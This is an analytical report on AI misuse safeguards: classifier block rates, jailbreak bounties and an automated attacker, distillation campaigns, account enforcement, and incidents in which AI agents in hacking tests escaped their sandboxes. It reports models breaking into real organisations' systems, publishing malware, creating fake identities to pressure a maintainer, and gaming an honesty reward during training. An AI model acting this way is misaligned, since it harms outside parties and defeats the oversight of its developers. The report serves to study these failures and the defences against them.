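Before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic ran several tests of the classifiers it planned to release. Each figure in the table is the share of cases in which the classifiers blocked the request or the answer.

| Test material | What it tests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of stand-in questions about hazardous knowledge | Coverage of the subject | 64.6% |
| The Virology Capabilities Test | Coverage of the subject | 72.3% |
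| Material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | Coverage of the actual threat | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered with known jailbreak methods (10,000 examples) | Resistance to known attacks | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had produced substantial detail in earlier bounty testing | Resistance to known attacks | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are less worrying than they look because both public tests exclude the most dangerous material, so a well-targeted guard should let some of their questions through. The previous classifiers blocked 93.1% of the attacks from the earlier bounty, so the new ones missed about a quarter as many.

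A miss rate of 1.7% would put the guard near the better end of the lowest safety integrity level for industrial trips. If misses were independent, someone who asked 30 dangerous questions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answered and practically no chance of getting all 30 answered. This supports Anthropic's view that the guard is most effective against people who need prolonged help. But misses are not independent when someone has a universal jailbreak, because a method that works for one question works for most of the others. The test also used attacks that Anthropic already knew about, and a new attack could succeed much more often.

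Anthropic therefore also relies on quick repairs. When staff learn of a new jailbreak, they use a language model to generate many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, training on the older half and testing on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also increased wrongful blocks on one set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

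With these repairs, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This target is modest by the standards of a chemical plant, where an automatic shutdown system that was out of order on 10% to 20% of days would not reach even the lowest safety integrity level. The target makes more sense if an attacker needs help for months and keeps losing access. An attacker who could ask everything important in an afternoon would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available.

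### Fable 5 and the cost of blocking too much

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifier guard to block almost all biology questions. Anthropic's assessments had shown that the model could give malicious users substantial help they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

When the guard blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so the customer still gets an answer. The guard therefore triggers a substitution. This is a better design than a plain refusal because a customer whose harmless question is blocked by mistake gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, and has less reason to look for a way around the guard. Workers leave light barriers alone more often than awkward doors for much the same reason. If a malicious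 user is passed to Opus 5 and gets past its safeguards, that model can't help them as much.

Even so, the broad guard sent harmless requests to the weaker model, Opus 5, including patients' questions about laboratory results and students' questions about basic biology. In August, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

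The 85% figure concerns false alarms, which inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful research and to dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends, but the announcement doesn't give the rate at which dangerous requests get through. Making a classifier less sensitive also reduces false alarms, so Anthropic would need to publish both rates, before and after the change, to show that the new classifier is better at telling requests apart.

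Anthropic's safety framework doesn't require this. It promises guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", and Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. The promise sets a minimum for the guards' strength but not for the protection they give, because guards as strong as those from 2025 protect less if attackers have better tools.

### Bounty hunters and an automated attacker

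Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its safeguards before criminals do. In 2025, its bug bounty programme offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on quality. Anthropic calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. The public learns little from the programme because, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal even weaknesses that the company has already fixed.

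In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all its bounty participants could together. The company had "moderate confidence" at the outset that it would succeed. *Previous goals* gives January 2027 as the deadline and 6 October 2026 as the date of completion.

Anthropic compared its automated system with human submissions on eight questions from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The bounties ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic tested the system on each question against three generations of classifiers that it had used in its products, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties lasted weeks to months.

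A Chinese news report from November, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), adds that the system is called Anvil and is built on Claude. It also reports that human testers in one bounty on a biology classifier spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks, and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In the public challenge of 2025, the successful participants had each taken about 50 hours to answer all eight questions. The later guards appear to be much harder for people to get past, although the questions and rules differed.

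They are evidently not hard enough for an automated attacker. The 24 pairs are not fully independent tests, because they reuse the same eight questions across successive versions of one product. The judgment that the system's findings were more substantial than the bounty hunters' was also Anthropic's own. But 23 wins and one draw leave little doubt about the direction of the result.

Bounty hunters are also a weaker benchmark than the best human testers. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the company gave British and American government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, which bounty hunters may lack. The scores let the testers refine their attacks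 instead of searching blindly.

The implications for safety depend on who else can do the same. Anthropic can run its system before every release and fix what it finds. A malicious outsider would need a comparably capable AI and an account that Anthropic didn't ban during the attempts. But Anthropic's argument in 2025 relied partly on how hard it would be to find a jailbreak before bounty hunters and others who were looking. If the right tool can find a serious weakness in two days, safety depends much more on how quickly staff learn of it and deploy a fix.

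### Exemptions for trusted users

Anthropic's staff can exempt customers from the guard. In 2025 the company gave some users with a legitimate business need access to models whose answers the real-time classifiers did not restrict. It vetted these users manually, checking the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies, and security. The company also watched for stolen access keys on the black market, because a thief using an exempted customer's key would also be exempt.

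The vetting and monitoring that replace the guard for these customers are administrative controls, but they can work well. An exempted laboratory is identifiable, has signed a contract and could damage its reputation, so it is more like the Norwegian firm with compulsory eye protection than an anonymous chatbot user is. Exemptions also give researchers with a real need another way to get answers, which reduces their incentive to attack the guard.

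But credentials are an imperfect guide to intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). There were five cases, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Neither account indicates that the scientists had exemptions, but the cases show that trained biologists with institutional backing, the people a vetting process is most likely to approve, can include some of those it is meant to keep out.

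Anthropic has since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it describes in its Fable 5 announcement as a way for life sciences professionals to use its models with more permissive biology safeguards. If some blocking remains for these users, this is safer than removing the guard entirely. But it also extends special access to a whole profession, and the more people Anthropic has to vet, the more the protection depends on the quality of each decision.

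Anthropic also has agreements with some customers not to retain their data. It says that offering this to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. A real-time guard can still block these customers' requests, but staff cannot search their conversations for jailbreaks later. In May 2026, after an internal review, Anthropic decided not to set a new public goal on the subject, though it said it had begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models.

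### Conversations the guard did not cover

The largest known gap came from missing classifier coverage, not jailbreaks. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside firms, to converse with its models and rate the answers for training. According to Constantin (2026), in the Next Web article *Anthropic Risk Report*, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on this traffic, which totaled 133 million conversations, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The outside firms had vetted them, but many of those firms could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that ASL-3 is meant to stop.

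The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the guard's blocking and its records of what it would have blocked, so nobody received an alert. The contractors did not have to defeat any safeguard. Somebody has to connect even a passive control to every route people use to reach the model, and check that it stays connected.

Anthropic considered a related failure when it introduced ASL-3 in May 2025. It wrote that if its output classifiers stopped working and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would treat this as worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare. The company also mentioned a preferable design, in which the model returns an error when the classifier is down. Engineers call this failing safe, and a well-designed press does the same by stopping when its guard loses power. The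 contractor platform instead let the model answer without a working classifier for eleven months, starting in May 2025.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had written on the platform during those months. According to Constantin, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tested the safeguards, which leaves 62 others. This suggests that little or no serious misuse occurred, but the company could not have known that at the time.

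Anthropic has retroactively raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Its main concern, as thezvi notes, is that the mistake makes other gaps of the same kind more likely. The risk report also describes a separate incident in which a few contractors obtained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Records of their conversations existed in that case, so the company could review them, and it judged the risk to be low.

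## Usage policies and account enforcement

Classifier guards cover only a few dangerous subjects. They do not stop a customer who wants fake product reviews or a fake dating service, so apart from the model's own training, the company has to rely on a usage policy and the staff who enforce it.

A usage policy by itself works like a warning sign in a factory. It tells honest customers where the limits are and gives the company grounds for closing an account, but it doesn't stop anyone from ignoring it. Enforcement corresponds to factory inspection. In the injury studies, inspections backed by penalties reduced injuries a little and advice hardly at all, while the Norwegian firm that dismissed workers for not wearing eye protection did far better than either. That firm could see who was breaking the rule, and dismissed workers could not come back under another name, as an AI company's banned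 customers often can.

### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends input to its models, including people who use Claude inside another company's product. Among other things, it forbids developing weapons, writing malware, committing fraud, sexualising children, deceiving voters and tracking people without their consent. It also bars customers from opening several accounts to avoid detection, returning after a ban or reselling access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) overlap with these rules. As of October 2025, they banned scams and election interference and required a person to review high-stakes decisions in fields such as credit, housing and law enforcement.

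Some rules require the customer to install a stronger control. If Claude operates equipment that could hurt someone, Anthropic requires the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, to enforce limits on things like speed and force. These limits are an engineering control, but Anthropic relies on the customer to install them and cannot see from its own servers whether the customer has done so.

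Anthropic can also change the rules, and may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with a warning, slower service, limits, a suspension or a permanent ban. It also reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it handles most enforcement directly with the user. Staff investigate a small number of more serious cases in depth, and the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

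Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that began with a blocked request and led to account bans. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more transmissible. Staff investigated further because a military institute was to carry out the work. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised their location and sent its traffic through a service that kept no records of the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

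The operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The block was automatic, but every later step depended on people deciding to investigate and then to act. The ban removed only the person's account.

Enforcement also works better for some rules than others. Two other researchers in the report were redesigning or cataloguing toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries, without asserting that they intended harm. A user's location is a matter of fact, like whether a worker is wearing safety glasses, but a user's purpose is often impossible to establish. A broker who bought equipment for Russian government and defence customers asked Claude about price quotes, tenders and suppliers, and each request looked mundane. Individual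 conversations also looked like harmless role play on a network of fake dating apps, whose operators used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people who talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks.

### What a count of bans leaves out

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or almost 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), so enforcement is more than a formality. But the total covers breaches of several sets of terms, including the rules on supported countries, and it counts accounts, not people. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A higher total next year could mean that misuse had grown, detection had improved, or the same people were coming back more often.

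Threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. In February 2026, OpenAI described bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives some idea of how long misuse can last. Members of an extortion group used one customer's stolen API key, a password that lets software use the model, for roughly three weeks. A hacker who attacked European political parties relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. Anthropic selected these cases as its most notable and novel, so they don't show how long detection typically takes.

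These reports also cannot show how much misuse companies missed. A company that bans 1,000 fraudsters may have caught nearly all of them or one in a hundred, and its report would look the same either way. A company could measure this by paying testers to break the rules in realistic ways without telling the enforcement team, then publishing the share of testers it caught and how long it took to catch them.

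It could also borrow a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one detection system finds 100 fraudulent accounts, a second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second system found 40% of the first system's accounts. If the two work independently, it probably found about 40% of all such accounts, which makes the total around 200. The true number would be higher if some accounts are hard for both systems to detect, but the public would still learn more from a minimum estimate than from a count of bans.

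### A rule that pays to break

The best-documented test of a usage rule concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids customers from training a model on Claude's answers without permission.

The rule protects Anthropic's business, but it also has a safety purpose. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability without its safeguards. Anthropic found in experiments that distilling a frontier model can help another model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even if the copied answers contain little about either subject. A competitor can therefore get some of what it would gain by stealing the model's weights, without breaching Anthropic's security.

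In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It responded with bans, better detection and stricter checks on the types of account most often exploited. In September it reported on seven companies and gave recent counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those counts.

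| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | At least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | At least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

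The February disclosure attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, so the July figure, which covers a single fortnight, is about 80 times as high. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and such counts also change as an investigation proceeds. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28 million over a different period. Even so, bans and public exposure evidently did not end the practice.

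Account bans are a weak deterrent when accounts are easy to replace. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. An account that survived for one day had already supplied hundreds of training examples, and its owner needed only another email address and payment card to replace it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A penalty deters someone only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain. Here the chance was high, but losing accounts was a tiny penalty compared with the expense of developing a frontier model.

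Some of the people whose requests reached Claude could not have knowingly followed Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. These customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, so they had no reason to read Anthropic's policy.

### The September accusation and the Chinese response

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory on distillation. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms of use. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. They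 judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but do not allege that it directed them.

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce had already said that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), after American officials threatened sanctions in July. The ministry also called the accusations a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

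The ministry has a point that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate in itself, and Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice begins. But this defence doesn't address the fake accounts and stolen cards, which would break most companies' terms whatever the customer did with the answers. The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, apparently to suggest there was no time to copy them. Anthropic's evidence weakens this argument. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

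Outsiders still have to take much of the evidence on trust because the underlying records are private. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. However, OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others in a February memo to Congress, as Mahmood noted in written testimony to a House committee. The White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Large-scale extraction very likely took place. It is far less certain how much the Chinese models gained from it, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them.

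The founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distilling its models when Stan wrote in August, though that doesn't prove that every researcher complied. But ByteDance could dismiss anyone who broke its rule, whereas Anthropic could only close the account of someone who had thousands more.

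### Making a breach less profitable

Anthropic has tried both to catch more distillers and to reduce what they gain. The reasoning a model produces before it answers is the most valuable material for training. Claude now summarises this reasoning, which makes a copied transcript less useful. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around an earlier protection by starting a new session and having Claude turn an encoded reference back into the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, a common step in such attacks.

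These are engineering controls, and one of them changed an attacker's behaviour. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Hospitals had a similar problem when they introduced safer needles but kept the old ones available.

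The US agencies suggest a more aggressive version, in which a company subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an innocent customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. A banned customer at least knows that something has gone wrong. Secretly worsened answers could themselves be a hazard for a hospital or an engineering firm.

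### Identity checks and their costs

In all these cases, a banned customer can easily open a new account, a weakness that identity checks address. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans users who don't provide it. The account then stays closed unless the user verifies their identity, instead of staying open until staff act. A ban also becomes a heavier penalty, since a second passport is much harder to get than a second email address.

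The identity check only starts once Anthropic suspects something, so it still depends on detection. Checking everyone at sign-up would remove that dependence but burden every honest user. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the company may store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. People may reasonably object to providing these for ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, and the stored data would attract thieves.

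Going without identity checks can also disrupt service. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government blocked foreign users from them. Techzine reports that the company could not immediately verify who its users were, so it took both models out of service for everyone.

The identity policy that Techzine describes also exempts business customers, including those who use the API, which limits its value against distillation because much of it comes through the API. A business is harder to verify than a person, because a genuine company can conceal who controls it. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a shell company, with no visible link to itself, to resell access to American models. Criminals can also defeat checks on individuals. One group in the September report got past the identity verification of online exchanges and marketplaces, and tricked real people into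 completing checks on its behalf. Someone who steals a verified customer's API key doesn't face a check.

Customer vetting works best when the company can withhold something the customer wants. Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences has a counterpart for cybersecurity. The company has concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot determine a user's intentions. For some models, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also override agreements not to retain data, which removes one of the ways the virologists' platform hid its activity.

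For ordinary accounts, a company could require an identity check only above a certain volume of requests. If unverified accounts were limited to 50 requests a day, Alibaba's peak traffic would have needed about 60,000 of them instead of 3,500. Most casual users would never reach the limit, so they wouldn't have to show a passport. The limit would also apply to every account automatically, before the enforcement team had noticed a pattern.

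## Staff procedures, for people and for AI agents

Rules that fail against anonymous account holders are more likely to work on a company's own staff. The injury evidence is only modestly encouraging, since Dyreborg and colleagues found one study in favour of administrative controls and no usable effect size.

Internal procedures at AI companies also have to cover AI agents, which are models that use tools to do long tasks with little supervision. Agents now write code and run experiments alongside employees. Like employees, they receive written instructions, so most of the rules for them are also administrative controls.

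### The published procedures and their record

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, approve each risk report and the plans that depend on it. Staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously to their choice of recipients, including an executive outside the officer's line of command. A board member receives any complaint about the officer. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, which gives people who know the facts a chance to object.

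Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work once its models can automate AI research, and to have AI search the logs for suspicious conduct by employees or models. It calls this goal "eyes on everything".

The table lists the main procedures and the public evidence that they work. The entries on training tasks and monitoring come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes the company's practices before and after that summer's incidents.

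| Procedure | Published form | Public evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Release sign-off | Two named executives approve | The pauses of 2026, but little on how often sign-off changes a plan |
| Review of training tasks | Software flags faulty tasks and staff decide | Staff withdrew over 10% of tasks for repair, but wrongly dismissed some warnings |
| Code review | Software checks infrastructure changes before they take effect | Little |
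| Logging and monitoring | Later review of most internal work by agents | Staff caught a training fault in February, but missed break-ins for months |
| Incident reporting | Public disclosure under set criteria | Several detailed disclosures since July |
| Channels for dissent | Anonymous reports and a promise of no retaliation | Little |

In the February case, a procedure worked as intended. During the training of Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version.

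By spring, however, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month while staff tested and repaired the tasks. The backlog resembles the alarm floods that HSE warns chemical plants about.

OpenAI also has a disclosure procedure. In September it published reports of six incidents in which models hid mistakes or broke rules, along with a framework for future disclosures (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). Such reports help other companies avoid the same faults, but they depend on someone first noticing the problem.

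Outsiders often can't tell who is responsible for a procedure. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined several companies' published frameworks and the relevant laws into a description of one typical developer. For each safety action, they asked who carries it out and how that person learns whether it worked. They found no one named as responsible for reporting incidents or as able to pause or restrict a model's use, although the documents did name someone who could extend a model's use before an audit was complete. Companies may well have assigned these tasks without disclosing it, and individual frameworks can be clearer than the combined description.

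Carlucci and colleagues found access controls and monitoring much better documented, but questioned their capacity. A monitoring system that responds within 30 minutes may be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume of code that agents write, or may start approving it out of habit.

### Four tests with an open connection

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic turns off the classifiers that would block such work for customers, to measure the model's full ability. Protecting everyone else then depends on keeping the test isolated from outside systems.

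In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own past test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

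The same chain of controls applied in all four incidents, starting with isolation. A test network without an internet connection is a strong engineering control, because a model cannot damage a system it cannot reach, however badly it behaves. Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither knew that the machines had live internet access. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every connection beforehand would have helped reveal the fault sooner.

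The instructions made the fault worse. Each prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and none specified which systems were off limits. A supervisor who wrongly tells an electrician that the power is off creates more danger than one who says nothing, because the electrician then has less reason to treat a wire as live.

That left the model's own judgement as the last control. The table summarises what each model did, based on the fuller assessment Anthropic published in September.

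| Model | Conduct after reaching real systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Treated an outside organisation as part of the exercise, entered its system and read one person's details | The model used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, assumed it was in scope, and took data | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
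| Mythos 5 | Explained away signs that the internet was real and published malicious software, which 15 outside machines installed | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Decided that the internet was a replica and broke into an outside company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Only the research model stopped because of its own judgement, and in July Anthropic took some encouragement from this. The September assessment was less encouraging. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of the replays would stop within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

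Anthropic also withdrew its July suggestion that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The suggestion had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Other copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the evidence from the run piece by piece and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. But during the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

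Outsiders' precautions limited the damage. Anthropic thinks all 15 machines belonged to security companies that routinely install new software to check it for malware, and the public repository removed the package within an hour. Even so, the model used credentials from one of those companies to enter that company's database. The two organisations Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

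### A stop command that did not work

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible, and used a command to abandon it. The command was misconfigured, so nothing happened. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, but between attempts it looked for other ways to finish the task and entered the outside organisation's system.

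This was equivalent to an emergency stop button on a factory machine that had not been wired up. Anthropic tested how much a working exit might have helped by giving the internal research model permission to abandon a task without penalty if its environment had failed. When replayed from the point where it found its target offline, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns. When replayed from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays. Permission to quit therefore seems to work best before an agent has started looking for alternatives.

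### The procedure behind the wall

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But in that effort it overlooked tests, especially those on contractors' systems. It reviewed most of these only afterwards and only in samples.

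The barrier on its own clusters therefore had no effect on Irregular's machines. Similarly, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations. In both cases the engineering control worked where it was in place, but a procedure failed to establish whether it was in place everywhere it should have been.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

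- Testers should block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation.
- They should have the model probe the sealed environment for weaknesses under close supervision.
- They should confirm that the task has a solution, since agents with an impossible task are more likely to look outside its limits.
- They should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.
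- They should monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Most of these are administrative controls that support an engineering control, much as a maintenance schedule keeps a press guard working. Anthropic made the last one more automatic for its own tests. If an agent tries to escape its environment or probe it aggressively, a classifier now blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests on records of the incidents, the new monitors reliably caught this behaviour.

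### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, though it had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes. The other was among 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

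In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Both responses were administrative controls that worked, applied by people outside the test. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

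The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the limits in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

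A well-rehearsed emergency procedure can work very well once it starts, but here it started late. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring did not pick up unusual traffic until 28 July. Within an hour of that alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

### Facts and rules

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the British incident to find out what would have stopped the model. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the outside world so that nobody could be harmed.

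Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers also paused it and asked about the situation directly. After about four additions, it began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 100% is too large to be chance. Anthropic ran comparable experiments on its own incidents. In the table, a "fact" is information about the target and a "rule" is an instruction about what the model may do.

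| Model and incident | Text added by the researchers | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, British test | Fact: 16 statements that person and internet were real | 100% | 100% |
| Mythos 5, British test | Rule: a ban on attacking, on top of the 16 statements | 100% | 12% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Fact: technical signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
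| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Rule: the limits of the task, immediately before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Rule: the same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's test | Fact: a record showing an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's test | Rule: a notice on the system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's test | Rule: a note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

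The percentages can't be compared across incidents because the researchers counted different actions over different lengths of time. Most of the 23% for Opus 4.7, for example, was reading pages, not changing anything. But within each incident, rules changed conduct much more than facts did.

The one exception was a single line stating unmistakably that Mythos 5 had reached a live machine on the public internet. Adding it stopped the original attack in every replay, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated target to attack instead.

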